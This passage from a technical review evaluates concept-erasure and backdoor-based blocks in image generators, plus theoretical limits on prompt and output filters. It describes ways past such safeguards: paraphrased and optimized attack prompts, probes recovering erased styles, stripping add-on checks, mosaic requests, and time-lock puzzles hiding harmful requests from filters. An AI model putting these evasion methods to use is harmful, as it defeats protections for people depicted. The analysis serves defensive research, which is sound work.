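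The gap between simple prompts and paraphrases is slightly larger than it appears. The unedited model fails to draw the object for 12.8% of the paraphrases, and these failures make every method look more effective. Relative to what the unedited model draws, MACE leaves 0.4% of the objects with simple prompts and 16% with paraphrases (13.8 / 87.2). The weaker version of ESD leaves 22% when users name the object and 72% when they describe it.

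The paraphrase percentages Xiong and colleagues report for single classes are all even numbers, which suggests 50 images per class and 500 in total. MACE's 13.8% would then be 69 images, and Receler's 10% would be 50. That difference could be chance, but MACE's increase from 0.4% to 13.8% is far too large to be.

The paraphrases change several things at once. "Jetliner" replaces the object's name, "soaring" and "skies" suggest the same object, and the sentence structure changes. The test therefore can't show how much of the gap comes from synonyms and how much from description. This hardly matters in practice, because users can combine all of these changes, and a score on one template gives little information about what happens when they do.

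### Editing the prompt's embedding instead

Semantic Surgery has by far the best result on paraphrases, but it doesn't change the model's weights. It changes the text encoder's output for each prompt before the image network receives it. With "airplane" as the forbidden concept, it works as follows:

1. The text encoder turns the prompt into its embedding e, which here means the vectors for all the tokens together.
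2. The software subtracts the embedding of an empty prompt from the embedding of "airplane". The difference, Δ, is the direction that stands for airplanes.
3. It calculates the cosine similarity α between e and Δ.
4. It converts α into a score ρ between 0 and 1 for how strongly the concept is present.
5. If ρ is at least 0.5, the image network receives e − ρΔ instead of e. Otherwise, the prompt stays as it is.

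The score comes from the formula

ρ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α − β) / γ))

Xiong and colleagues set β to −0.12 for objects and γ to 0.02. A prompt with α = −0.08 has a score of 0.88, so the software subtracts 88% of the airplane direction. A prompt with α = −0.16 has a score of 0.12, and the software leaves it unchanged.

This design suits paraphrases because it compares the meaning of the whole prompt with the concept and subtracts the direction from every token's vector, so a concept that has spread to other words is less likely to remain. The drawback is that a prompt scoring below the 0.5 threshold isn't edited at all. A description with α = −0.125 scores 0.44 and reaches the image network unchanged, whereas one with α = −0.115 loses 56% of the airplane direction.

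Xiong and colleagues define robustness to paraphrases as the requirement that a small change in the embedding changes the result only slightly. This requirement can't hold at the threshold, where the subtraction jumps from nothing to half the direction. It also covers only small changes, and a paraphrase's embedding may not be close to the original prompt's.

The 2.0% in the table also depends on a second step. After the model makes a picture, an image detector looks for the forbidden object, and if it finds one, the software repeats the process with a stronger subtraction. Without this check, the object remained in 4.0% of the images from simple prompts and 6.4% of those from paraphrases. The 6.4% is still better than Receler's 10% on paraphrases, but by a much smaller margin, and on simple prompts MACE, Receler, UCE and Ablating Concepts all do better.

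The image check helps because a prompt can lead the model to draw a concept that the text barely expresses. Xiong and colleagues give the example of a road, which the model often draws with trees beside it. If the prompt doesn't suggest trees, its score for "tree" would normally be too low to trigger subtraction, but the detector still finds the trees in the image. Semantic Surgery thus gets part of its generality the same way an operator does by checking finished images.

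Handling each prompt separately also helps with long lists. When Xiong and colleagues blocked 100 celebrities at once, Semantic Surgery scored 0.965 on a measure that combines removing those celebrities with keeping 100 others, where 1 is perfect. MACE scored 0.892, UCE 0.554 and Receler 0.441. Semantic Surgery subtracts only the names it finds in the current prompt, while the other methods have to fit changes for all 100 into the same model. If a prompt contains two related concepts, such as a gull and a sparrow, Semantic Surgery encodes them together as one phrase so that it subtracts what all birds have in common only once.

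People who download the model can leave out all of this extra software, so the method with the best paraphrase result gives no protection in the setting for which Wu and colleagues built their backdoor.

### Does nudity follow the same pattern?

For nudity, Xiong and colleagues used I2P, a collection of 4,703 prompts written by real users, and counted the exposed body parts that the detector NudeNet found in the images. It found 751 in the unedited model's images. Slightly more than half were armpits, bellies and feet, so the total overstates the amount of explicit content.

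The ranking is close to that for object paraphrases. ESD on the cross-attention layers left 410 detections, Ablating Concepts 215, UCE 165, Receler 159 and MACE 123. Receler and MACE have swapped places, but Receler's total may be wrong, since its figures for the separate body parts add up to only 120.

The clear exception is the version of ESD that changes the other layers. It left only 55 detections, fewer than MACE, although it did much worse on objects. This may be because many I2P prompts lead to nudity without mentioning it. Weakening the model's response to a word does little in those cases, while changing layers other than cross-attention may make nudity less likely for any prompt.

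Semantic Surgery left one detection with the image check and 47 without it. The figure of one is less impressive than it looks, because the image check for nudity triggers a second attempt whenever NudeNet detects any, and the researchers also used NudeNet to count the remaining detections. For objects, they avoided this problem by using different detectors for the check and the measurement.

I2P contains ordinary language, so it is more relevant to generality than attack prompts are. But it doesn't pair simple and reworded prompts for the same picture, so unlike the object test, it can't be used to measure how much protection a method loses when a prompt is reworded.

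Receler failed on 4.2% of 380 attack prompts that software had optimized to get nudity past erasure. MACE failed on 4.0%, and Semantic Surgery without its image check failed on 1.1%. Receler and MACE failed more often on ordinary descriptions of objects than on these attacks. The two tests used different concepts and detectors, so this doesn't prove that paraphrases are harder to block, but a low failure rate on attack prompts can't replace a paraphrase test.

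### Erasing a concept from a shared add-on file

Besides pseudo-words, people share larger add-on files made with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Each file contains a correction ΔW for each of several matrices in the image network, stored as two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is ΔW. For an original matrix with 768 rows and 768 columns, ΔW has 589,824 entries, while B and A with a width of 128 have 196,608 entries together. Chen and colleagues give a typical file size of about 100 megabytes, compared with more than 5 gigabytes for many complete models.

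Their method, LoRAShield, lets a platform edit an uploaded file without the pictures that its creator trained it on, which THEMIS can't do. The creator names a concept to block, and the platform's software then does the following:

1. A language model writes five synonyms and five antonyms of the concept. For "modern", these could include "contemporary" and "archaic". If a concept has no antonym, an empty prompt takes its place.
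2. The text encoder turns them into vectors.
3. The software adjusts ΔW so that the cross-attention layers turn the synonyms' vectors into what the original file made of the antonyms' vectors. A penalty keeps the new ΔW close to the old one.
4. Before each adjustment, the software shifts the matrices slightly in the direction that would weaken the block most. It calculates the adjustment from there, so that the block doesn't depend on exact values.
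5. After ten adjustments, the software splits ΔW into two thin matrices again, so the file keeps its format.

With W as the model's own matrix, α as the strength at which the user loads the file, s as a synonym's vector and a as an antonym's vector, the software tries to minimize

‖s(W + αΔW_new) − a(W + αΔW)‖²

The edit takes about 14 seconds. The edited matrices process every word of the prompt, so while the file is loaded, the block can affect any subject in the picture, whereas a backdoor in a pseudo-word reacts only in prompts that contain S*.

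Chen and colleagues argue that an edit based only on the concept's name would block that exact word but fail on others. They added the synonyms (semantic augmentation) and the weakening shifts (robust optimization) to prevent this. They tested each addition by editing a file for a 3D drawing style with and without it. The table shows the images' average CLIP similarity to the concept, where lower is better, and a nudity score based on NudeNet.

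| Version of the edit | Similarity to the concept | Nudity score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither addition | 14.60 | 0.02 |
| Semantic augmentation only | 14.55 | 0.00 |
| Robust optimization only | 14.53 | 0.00 |
| Both additions | 14.20 | 0.00 |

The unprotected file scored 20.43 and 0.63 in the main experiment, so the basic edit accounts for almost all of the improvement. Semantic augmentation alone lowers the similarity by 0.05 points. Both additions together lower it by 0.40 points, but even that effect is doubtful. The main experiment gives 15.53 for what seems to be the same setup with both additions, which is worse than the 14.60 without them, and the two runs differ by more than 0.40 points.

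The similarity score also comes from prompts that contain the blocked word, so it measures whether the synonyms help with that word, though they are meant to help with other words. Chen and colleagues also score prompts that express the concept differently. In the main experiment, that score fell from 16.90 to 14.73, which suggests that the block extends to some other wordings. They don't report it for the ablation, so we don't know how much semantic augmentation contributes to generality.

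In their overview of earlier methods, Chen and colleagues mark ESD as able to generalize to related prompts and UCE as unable. But in the object test by Xiong and colleagues, UCE left fewer objects than either version of ESD when prompts were paraphrased, which illustrates how little readers can learn from a yes-or-no claim about generality.

### Retraining the text encoder

*TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) retrains the text encoder and leaves the image network unchanged, as Zhao and colleagues did with Buster. TEA's target for each harmful prompt is a harmless version of the same scene rather than a cat, so a prompt for a nude woman in a forest should give the same result as "a woman in a forest".

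For nudity, a language model wrote 50 explicit prompts and five harmless versions of each, giving 250 pairs. A second network, the discriminator, receives the encoder's output for single tokens and learns to tell whether they come from an explicit or a harmless prompt. At the same time, the encoder learns to make explicit prompts look harmless to the discriminator. A penalty keeps the encoder's output for harmless prompts close to its original output. Training takes about five seconds.

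The theory behind this is a limit on how often the forbidden content can still appear:

R(explicit) ≤ R(harmless) + d / 2

For each kind of prompt, R is the share of images that contain the forbidden content. The quantity d measures how well the best possible classifier could tell explicit prompts from harmless ones by their encoder output. It is twice the difference between the share of explicit prompts and the share of harmless prompts that the classifier labels as explicit. If harmless prompts lead to nudity 1% of the time and this difference is at most five percentage points, explicit prompts lead to nudity at most 6% of the time.

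The inequality applies to the average over a given collection of explicit prompts. It doesn't limit the success rate of the single worst prompt, which a persistent user will look for. It also holds only if the outputs are hard to separate for that whole collection, and training uses just 50 explicit prompts.

An experiment by Farashah and colleagues helps explain why blocks on single words fail. They marked the words in each training prompt that express nudity and retrained only the encoder's output for those words. Attack prompts from three collections then succeeded 11.8% of the time on average, compared with 1.1% when training covered all the words. The encoder's output for "woman" and "forest" also carries traces of "nude". The researchers add that a sentence can express a concept without any particular word for it, leaving nothing to mark.

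The same attacks succeeded on average 92.6% of the time against the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, 43.4% against UCE and 32.6% against ESD. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, a newer model with three text encoders, TEA lowered the attack success rate from 42.8% to 7.5%.

Farashah and colleagues cite paraphrased prompts as one motivation for their method, but they don't report a separate test with paraphrases. The closest evidence is I2P, where TEA left eight NudeNet detections. They report this as a reduction of more than 99%, so the unedited model must have had over 800 detections, while Xiong and colleagues counted 751. The two tests therefore weren't identical, but TEA seems to do about as well on these prompts as Semantic Surgery, and without an image check.

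### Training on pictures instead of words

*VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to removing the ability to draw a concept. It trains the image network on pairs of pictures, one with the concept and one without. For Van Gogh's style, an image editor turned each painting into a realistic version of the same scene. For nudity, it added clothes and left the rest of the picture unchanged.

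The software compresses the first picture, adds noise to it and trains the network to remove the noise in such a way that the second picture appears. Let z be the first picture in compressed form, z′ the second one and ε the added noise. The noisy picture is

zₜ = aₜz + sₜε

where aₜ and sₜ determine how much picture and how much noise it contains. For the network to arrive at z′, it has to estimate the noise as

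ε′ = (zₜ − aₜz′) / sₜ

Suppose z is 2, z′ is 1, ε is 0.5, aₜ is 0.8 and sₜ is 0.6. Then zₜ is 1.9 and ε′ is about 1.83. If the network subtracts 0.6 × 1.83 from 1.9 and divides by 0.8, the result is 1, the value in the second picture.

The network is trained to do this both with the picture's own description as the prompt and with an empty prompt. Xiang and colleagues tested versions trained with one or both kinds of prompt, using their own probe, which tries to recover the concept without any text. The probe recovered Van Gogh's style in 66% of cases when training had used only descriptions, in 2% when it had used only empty prompts, and never when it had used both.

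The same probe brought the style back in 60% of cases after ESD and 72% after MACE, although these models had produced it for only 2% and 4% of standard prompts. The models had therefore kept most of their ability to paint like Van Gogh, but rarely did so when asked in the usual way. This fits the object test, where the models drew objects from descriptions that they no longer drew by name.

However, a user who can only type prompts may never reach that remaining ability. Another method, STEREO, blocked the style against all five prompt-based attacks in the comparison, but the text-free probe still succeeded in 46% of cases. Good erasure on the text side could be enough for an online service, while what remains in the weights matters more if people can download the model.

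VisualErase should handle paraphrases well if it has removed the ability to draw the concept. The main experiments by Xiang and colleagues don't test this directly, because they use standard prompts and seven attacks but no ordinary paraphrases. VisualErase kept the success rate of every attack at 0% for Van Gogh's style, at most 8% for the singer Taylor Swift, and at most 0.1% for nudity.

The nudity figures are not comparable with those for TEA, because Xiang and colleagues found that NudeNet often flags harmless pictures and replaced it with a model that can interpret images. For the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, Farashah and colleagues report that prompts from one of the attacks succeeded 98.1% of the time, while Xiang and colleagues report 70.5%. Since the results differ this much before any erasure, we can't tell which of two methods from different papers generalizes better from a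 gap of a few percentage points.

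## How much does a success rate near 100 per cent show?

Automatic detectors can give conflicting results even on images from an unedited model, so Wu and colleagues had people judge their images. Most of the resulting protection success rates (PSRs) for protected pseudo-words are above 90%. How reassuring these rates are depends on how the judges decided and how many phrasings the rates cover.

### How the judges decide

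Wu and colleagues generate images by putting the censored word into randomly chosen prompt templates that they kept out of training. They show the images to 100 people aged 21 to 30 (69 men and 31 women), who answer a yes-or-no question about each one, such as whether it represents "a photo of * on fire". The researchers don't ask whether the protection worked, and they include harmless images to hide the questionnaire's purpose.

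This hides the purpose well, but a "no" counts as protection even though it can mean several things. In their example with a PSR of 7/8, two of the seven protected images merely show the subject clothed, so the backdoor visibly worked in only five of the eight images (62.5%).

### When the judges disagree

Wu and colleagues measure agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a statistic for more than two judges:

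κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of pairs of judges who give the same answer about an image, averaged over all images. Pₑ is the share of pairs that would agree if the judges answered at random but said "no" as often as they did in the study. Kappa is 1 if the judges always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance.

For the protected pseudo-word in the nudity case on Latent Diffusion, the PSR is 100% but kappa is only 0.48. A kappa below 1 means the judges disagreed, so at least one judge must have said "yes" to at least one image.

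These figures could arise if the judges disagreed about only one of 100 images. If 49 of the 100 judges say "yes" to that image and everyone says "no" to the others, 99.51% of all answers are "no", which rounds to 100%. About half of the pairs of judges agree on the disputed image, so P is 0.99495. Pₑ is 0.9951² + 0.0049² = 0.99025, so kappa is 0.48. The published 100% could therefore include an image that almost half the judges took for the forbidden picture. Other patterns of answers would fit too, and Wu and colleagues don't say whether they average the answers or take a majority vote on each image.

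The PSR for nudity on Stable Diffusion 2.1 is 97%, but the paper lists six images that many judges thought should have been censored. If there were about 100 images and half the judges objected to each of the six, the average would be 97%. Three images that every judge considered failures would give the same average. Six disputed images may well be worse than three clear failures for the person in the pictures.

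Wu and colleagues prefer a low kappa for protected pseudo-words, because high agreement can mean that the judges all recognized a real failure. Their example is the burning tower on Latent Diffusion, where kappa was 0.82. But when agreement is low, the verdict on an image depends on who looks at it.

The PSR of 99.5% for the prompt "Fire, S\*" is probably an average of the judges' answers about the 100 images that Wu and colleagues generated. With 100 judges, that would mean 50 "yes" answers out of 10,000. Those answers could all concern the same image or be spread across as many as 50 images.

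### Telling a block from a bad drawing

Since PSR counts bad drawings as protection too, Wu and colleagues' CLIP scores are needed to tell what the images show. Each kind of result should give a different pattern:

| Image produced by "a naked S*" | Counts towards PSR | Similarity to subject | Similarity to target | Match with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teapot | yes | low | high | low |
| Clothed subject | yes | high | low | low |
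| Unrecognizable picture | yes | low | low | low |
| Forbidden picture | no | high | low | high |

In the nudity case on Stable Diffusion 2.1, similarity to the subject fell from 0.79 with the ordinary pseudo-word to 0.47 with the protected one, while similarity to the target rose from 0.51 to 0.75. This is the same pattern as with the teapot, so poorly drawn images can't explain the result. But the scores are averages, so they don't show whether a few images went wrong.

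PSR can rise without the protection working any better. In one tampering test, Wu and colleagues added random noise to the numbers in a protected pseudo-word. With a moderate amount of noise, PSR fell to about 93%. With more noise it rose again, but only because the images no longer looked like the subject.

The same problem affects tests of concept erasure. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025), a benchmark of five erasure methods, used short descriptions without names to request images of 50 celebrities. After erasure with MACE, 97.9% of the images didn't show the celebrity, but the figure was already 96.0% for the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, which couldn't match the descriptions to the celebrities. When the prompts used names, the figure was 10.3% for the unedited model and 97.3% after MACE, so the erasure had a large effect on those prompts.

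Tests that use synonyms also need a baseline from an unedited model. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that a classifier recognized the intended object in only 58.5% of the images that an unedited model made from synonyms. Without that baseline, the other 41.5% would be counted as successful erasure.

Using software instead of human judges can add errors. Wei and colleagues labelled samples of images by hand to check their object classifier. It correctly classified 97% of the images from the unedited model but only 68% of those from edited models, where objects may be distorted or half erased. The two alternatives they tried did even worse on the edited models.

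### What a test without failures can prove

Suppose a prompt produces 100 images and none of them shows the forbidden picture. The true failure rate could still be above zero, since a rare failure may not turn up in 100 attempts. To find an upper limit, statisticians look for the failure rate p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05

The solution is p = 2.95%, so with 95% confidence the prompt fails at most about 3% of the time. When a trial of n patients finds no side effects, medical researchers can use the rule of three, which puts the upper limit on the rate of side effects at 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples above 30, but also recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. For images, that means asking how reliably the judges recognize a failure.

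The limit of 3% applies only to the prompt that produced the images. To learn about other phrasings, one has to count phrasings instead of images. Call a template "failing" if it lets the forbidden picture through in more than, say, one image in ten. If none of n randomly drawn templates is failing, the largest share of failing templates that remains plausible is 1 − 0.05^(1/n):

| Templates tested, none failing | Share of all templates that could still be failing |
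|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Five templates are far too few for the rule of three, which would give a limit of 60%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* presents a formula for small samples that also works for other confidence levels. Accepting 80% confidence would lower the limit for five templates from 45% to 28%, which is still a weak assurance.

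Wu and colleagues' test with moved words used five templates, which they don't describe drawing at random and which seem to have been picked to illustrate different positions of the censored word. Hand-picked templates support no such limit, not even 45%, because they have no statistical connection to the untested phrasings. The block's success on five quite different sentences is still useful evidence, but it is not statistical evidence, and its strength depends on whether there is a reason to expect other sentences to behave similarly.

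Generating more images from the same templates doesn't show whether the block works for other phrasings. Five hundred images without the blocked content would put the failure rate at no more than 0.6% if they were a random sample of everything users might request. If they all come from five templates, they are strong evidence that the block works for those templates but very little evidence that it works for any other phrasing.

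### One failure is enough

A user who wants a forbidden picture needs only one, and can generate images until it appears. If each image has a 97% chance of being blocked, the chance of at least one failure in 50 independent images is

1 − 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 78%

If images fail independently, a success rate (PSR) of 97% gives a 50% chance that at least one of 23 images shows the blocked content. At a PSR of 99.5%, the chance is still 22% for 50 images. At 95% confidence, a test on 100 images with no failures can't exclude a failure rate of almost 3%, which would mean a 78% chance of at least one failure in 50 images.

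These calculations assume that every image has the same chance of failing. In practice, some phrasings may fail far more often than others, and an average hides this. Imagine two blocks, each tested on 100 phrasings and each with a PSR of 97%:

- The first lets 3% of the images through for every phrasing.
- The second stops everything for 97 phrasings and nothing for the other three.

The two blocks work equally well against a user who picks a phrasing at random and makes one image. A determined user who faces the second block needs to try about 25 different phrasings on average to find one of the three that get past it every time. That user can then share the phrasing with others. The first block has no phrasing that always gets past it.

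In *I-CARE* (2026), a study of the side effects of concept erasure, the average results hid an exception. The researchers erased ten kinds of places, one at a time, and looked at how this affected pictures of all ten. Using ten prompts instead of one hardly changed the average results. But after they replaced "football field" with "the moon", the moon also appeared in pictures of basketball courts under most prompts, while prompts for a crowded court produced normal sports venues. The researchers suggest that this may be because a moon can't be crowded. This exception involved an unwanted side effect, but a block can also fail under certain prompts with little change in the average.

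Researchers could report the PSR of the worst phrasing alongside the average, but the worst of many small samples looks bad by chance even if all phrasings are equally safe. With 100 phrasings, eight images each and a true PSR of 97% for every phrasing, about two phrasings would have two or more failures, and thus a measured PSR of 75% or less. Generating new images for the worst phrasings would show whether they are really weaker.

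Testing with a fixed list of prompts also doesn't adapt to earlier results, as a determined user would. *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore argues for tests that go beyond such lists. An adaptive search can prove that some phrasing gets past the block, but if it finds none, the strength of that evidence depends on how thorough the search was.

### What a good test would hold out

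A test of generality must use phrasings that differ meaningfully from those used in training. Wu and colleagues test on held-out templates, which is enough to show that the vector works on sentences it wasn't trained on. But all the sentences in their main test follow a few grammatical patterns, so the held-out templates may be very similar to the training ones. A stricter test would hold out whole sentence types, such as every sentence in which the censored word comes after S*.

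To test synonyms, the researchers would divide the words before training and keep related forms together, since "burned" is hardly a new word if "burning" is on the list. They would also need descriptions that contain neither the censored word nor a synonym, and would need to check that people understand what the descriptions refer to. Otherwise, the model might produce a harmless picture only because the description was too vague.

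A study should report results separately for each group, next to results for an ordinary pseudo-word on the same prompts. For a fixed number of images, it's better to test more phrasings than to generate more images per phrasing. *TILDE* (2026), a study of an erasure method, does this with 20 prompts per concept and eight images per prompt, and keeps all these prompts out of training.

Among the benchmarks of 2025 and 2026, Wei and colleagues' comes closest to this design. It covers 79 objects, each with its name, ten synonyms, five short descriptions and five long ones. A long description of a dog, for example, begins "A loyal and energetic companion with a wagging tail". Four native English speakers checked a sample of the descriptions by matching each to one of five concepts, and they were right 91% of the time for short descriptions and 93% for long ones. Wei and colleagues also publish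 results for the unedited model, which allow a correction for ordinary failures. The table gives the share of images in which the classifier still found the object.

| Wording of the request | Unedited model | UCE | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 94.3% | 17.4% | 1.4% |
| Synonym | 59.1% | 19.9% | 9.5% |
| Short description | 70.7% | 22.0% | 23.6% |
| Long description | 76.8% | 26.2% | 29.5% |

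After editing with MACE, the model draws the blocked object 1.5% as often as the unedited model when prompts name it (1.4 / 94.3), and 38% as often when prompts describe it at length (29.5 / 76.8). MACE is clearly better than UCE when prompts name the object, but not when they describe it. The classifier errs so often on edited models that the small differences between MACE and UCE on descriptions mean little. In Xiong and colleagues' test, MACE also beat UCE on paraphrases, so even the ranking of two methods can depend on who wrote the prompts.

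The benchmark doesn't test whether a blocked word stays blocked when moved to another phrasing, because it puts every object name and synonym into the single template "an image of ...". It also has only five short descriptions per object, which are too few to show much about any one object, although there are 395 in total. The prompts are public, so developers can train on them, and the prompts would then no longer be held out.

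According to Wei and colleagues, only three of ten earlier benchmarks use prompts that avoid the concept's name. They criticize one of the three, from *Erasing More Than Intended?*, for relying on synonyms of a few words, such as "physical combat" for "fight". They list the *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024), which covers 33 concepts including nudity, among those that use only direct prompts.

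*eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) provides software that runs twelve erasure methods through the same nine measurements. It scores user-written prompts separately from prompts that an automated search has optimized against the erasure, so it distinguishes ordinary use from conditions closer to the worst case. But none of the nine measurements separates synonyms from descriptions. All of these benchmarks also test blocks that a provider has applied to its own model or service, and none tests a block inside a shared concept file.

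## Can every phrasing be covered, and at what cost?

A defender could try to write out every sentence that combines the subject with the censored meaning, then test the block on each one. Suppose S* is the Eiffel Tower and the creator wants to block "on fire". Take 24 templates and two places for the censored word, before and after S*. Add 12 words for fire (Wu and colleagues used groups of 8 to 15 synonyms), 20 settings such as "in snow" or "at night", and 10 camera angles. The number of phrasings is

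24 × 2 × 12 × 20 × 10 = 115,200

With eight images per phrasing, a judge would have to look at 921,600 images, which would take 512 hours at two seconds each. Adding another detail with ten options would multiply the work by ten. Training doesn't cover the list either, since it uses roughly 50,000 backdoor examples, fewer than one for every two phrasings.

Testing all 115,200 prompts is impractical, but blocking them is easier. A keyword filter that lists those 12 words rejects every prompt, because each contains at least one of them. Real lists are often short. The keyword filter in *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a safety benchmark for image models, has 1,082 terms in 14 categories. The longest lists are for logos (440 terms), political figures (202) and cartoon characters (198), which all have names that someone can look up. The other eleven categories have only 20 to 34 terms each, although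 there are many more ways to describe a theft than to name a cartoon character.

The main difficulty is that a prompt can describe a scene without using any listed word, as the starry night prompt did with Van Gogh's style. The meaning may also depend on knowledge that a filter lacks. *CuRSE-Bench* (2026), which studies cultural blind spots in safety tests, reports that a prompt filter blocked only 1.1% of culture-specific test prompts and 7.9% of control prompts. Adding more templates to the grid above would not reveal such gaps, because all its prompts are built around the same 12 words.

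### Theoretical limits on censoring by meaning

Two theoretical papers argue that no filter can close all such gaps. Both are about language models, so their arguments apply to image models only if their assumptions also hold there.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes rules about meaning, such as "no instructions for illegal acts", from rules about the text itself, such as "no word from this list". One of its arguments against rules about meaning uses Rice's theorem, which states that no general procedure can tell from a program's text whether the program's behaviour has a certain property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A filter therefore can't reliably recognize every harmful program that a user submits or a language model writes.

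Glukhov and colleagues' theorem doesn't carry over to ordinary image models. A prompt such as "a photo of S* on fire" is not a program, and the model stops after a fixed number of steps. The operator can find out what a prompt produces from a given starting noise by running the model and looking at the picture. Glukhov and colleagues concede that, even for programs, the theorem technically doesn't apply to real computers, which have limited memory and input length.

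A CLIP encoder reads at most 75 tokens between the start and end markers, so a model that uses one has a finite number of possible prompts. But even a dictionary of only 10,000 tokens would allow 10³⁰⁰ different full-length prompts, too many to check in practice.

Another argument by Glukhov and colleagues concerns a model's outputs. It has two assumptions:

- The model can rewrite its output in any code the user specifies.
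- A coded version of a forbidden text is also forbidden if the user knows how to decode it.

Suppose a filter allows some texts and forbids others. For any allowed text, there is a code in which that text stands for a forbidden one. The filter has no information about which codes the user knows, so under the second assumption it must forbid the allowed text too. A consistent filter therefore has to forbid everything or allow everything.

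The proof is valid, but it uses a very strict standard, under which the filter must reject any text that could be a code, however unlikely. Ordinary image models also don't meet the first assumption, because they draw what a prompt describes and can't encrypt the picture on request. A system that combines an image model with a language model and programming tools comes closer to meeting it.

Glukhov and colleagues also describe mosaic prompts, in which a user splits a request into harmless parts, submits each in a separate conversation, and combines the results. A filter that checks one request or output at a time doesn't have the information to recognize the whole.

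This argument applies more directly to images. The block on S* allows a normal picture of the Eiffel Tower, and the same model can draw a house on fire without S*. Someone with photo-editing software could combine the two, even if the block worked for every phrasing. However, that person has to combine the images instead of the model, and could have done the same with two ordinary photographs. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, which is that the user must already know how the parts fit together.

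### Can a fast filter understand everything a slow model does?

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a different kind of limit, based on computing time. For some language models, no prompt filter works if it runs much faster than the model. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to set up but slow to solve.

A small example of such a puzzle is to start with 2, square it ten times, and keep only the remainder after dividing by 77. The answer is 16. Anyone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can take a shortcut. Squaring 2 ten times raises it to the power 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and they can replace that exponent with its remainder after dividing by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. The remainder is 4, and 2⁴ is 16. With two very large primes and billions of squarings, the shortcut still takes little time, but experts know of no fast way to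 solve the puzzle without the primes.

The proof combines such a puzzle with a specially constructed language model:

1. The sender creates a puzzle and encrypts a harmful request, using the solution as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random data.
2. A program that writes innocent prompts normally makes random choices between possible next words. The sender uses the data from step 1 for these choices, so the resulting prompt reads like any other innocent prompt.
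3. The language model recovers the data from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

A much faster filter can't solve the puzzle in time, so it can't distinguish this prompt from innocent ones. The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist and that innocent prompts are varied enough to hide the data. It also requires a model that performs step 3, and Ball and colleagues admit that this behaviour may be contrived. They defend the result by noting that, in cryptography, weaknesses that first seemed artificial have later led to real attacks.

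They conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe in general. The theorem supports their warning against guarantees for every possible model, but it doesn't show that filters must fail for any particular model in use. Stable Diffusion's text encoder isn't known to be able to solve puzzles hidden in a prompt. Latent Guard, the filter by Liu and colleagues, uses the image model's text encoder, so it has the same information about the prompt as the image network, but predicting what the network will draw from that information is still hard.

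The theorem may be more relevant to systems in which a large language model rewrites the prompt first, as in DALL·E 3. If the filter is much smaller than the language model, the two may interpret the same prompt differently. A practical example wouldn't need cryptography, just a description that the language model interprets better than the filter does.

Ball and colleagues prove a similar limit for filters that check outputs, including filters that use more computing time than the model. In the proof, they define harm through a hidden message that the filter can't read. They also note that output filters are easy to build when harm is easy to recognize. A burning tower is easy to recognize, so this theorem gives little reason to doubt image checks, though they have other weaknesses in practice.

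### A block can be useful without being complete

None of these theorems proves that a block on "on fire" must miss some paraphrase in Stable Diffusion. The case against complete coverage is mainly practical, because people can describe a scene in very many ways and tests keep finding descriptions that get through. Wu and colleagues write of their backdoor that "we cannot theoretically prove that THEMIS prevents all unsafe cases", but they maintain that it makes unsafe images much harder to produce.

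How much harder a block makes it to get a matching image depends on how long each attempt takes. In the nudity case on Stable Diffusion 2.1, the block cut the share of matching images from 53% to 3%. If attempts are independent, a user needs 33 images on average to get a match (1 / 0.03) instead of about two. At five seconds per image on a home computer, that takes less than three minutes, so the block will stop people who try once or twice but not someone willing to wait.

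An online service can prevent more misuse at the same failure rate, because the operator can notice dozens of suspicious requests from one account and suspend it. For this reason, Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating censorship as a security problem. Computer security often deals with problems that have no complete solution, and uses access controls and monitoring to limit the damage.

Complete coverage is possible if the provider stops accepting free text. Glukhov and colleagues describe a system that accepts only approved inputs, so that the provider can check everything it might produce. For an image service, this could be a menu of 200 finished prompts. Users couldn't get around the block by rewording a prompt, but they also couldn't ask for anything new. Most defenders accept a milder version of this tradeoff, blocking some harmless phrasings in order to block more unwanted ones.

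### More training sentences made the backdoor less selective

Using a wider range of training sentences to make a concept file's block more general may also disrupt harmless prompts. Wu and colleagues trained the backdoor with lists of 30, 50 and 100 templates while leaving the list of harmless sentences unchanged. As the backdoor list grew, images from harmless prompts looked less like the subject, and arbitrary words began to trigger the target image. The researchers chart the falling similarity but don't report how often harmless words triggered the backdoor.

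They argue that training the vector to produce the same picture across different sentences also trains it to override the other words in the prompt. This unintended effect gets stronger as the sentences become more varied, and eventually harmless words can trigger the teapot too.

The imbalance between the two lists probably makes this worse. If the word "depiction" appears in several backdoor sentences but in no harmless ones, it predicts the teapot during training as reliably as "on fire" does, so it could become part of the trigger. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem in their filter by pairing each harmful prompt with a harmless version in almost the same words.

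Wu and colleagues don't report trying such pairs, and their other results suggest that a pseudo-word would benefit less from them than a filter would. When they trained an ordinary pseudo-word, without a backdoor, on the full list of CLIP templates instead of a small selection, the images looked more like the subject but matched their prompts much less well. Varied harmless sentences thus train the vector to ignore harmless words, just as varied backdoor sentences train it to produce the teapot everywhere.

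As a compromise, they vary only the harmless sentences. The probability γ of dropping or switching tokens is 0.1 for Latent Diffusion and 0.5 for Stable Diffusion. Higher values improved the likeness of the subject, but images generated with the pseudo-word followed the rest of the prompt less closely. The backdoor sentences stay few and uniform, so the censored word remains the clearest difference between them and the harmless ones.

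### What the block costs the subject's likeness

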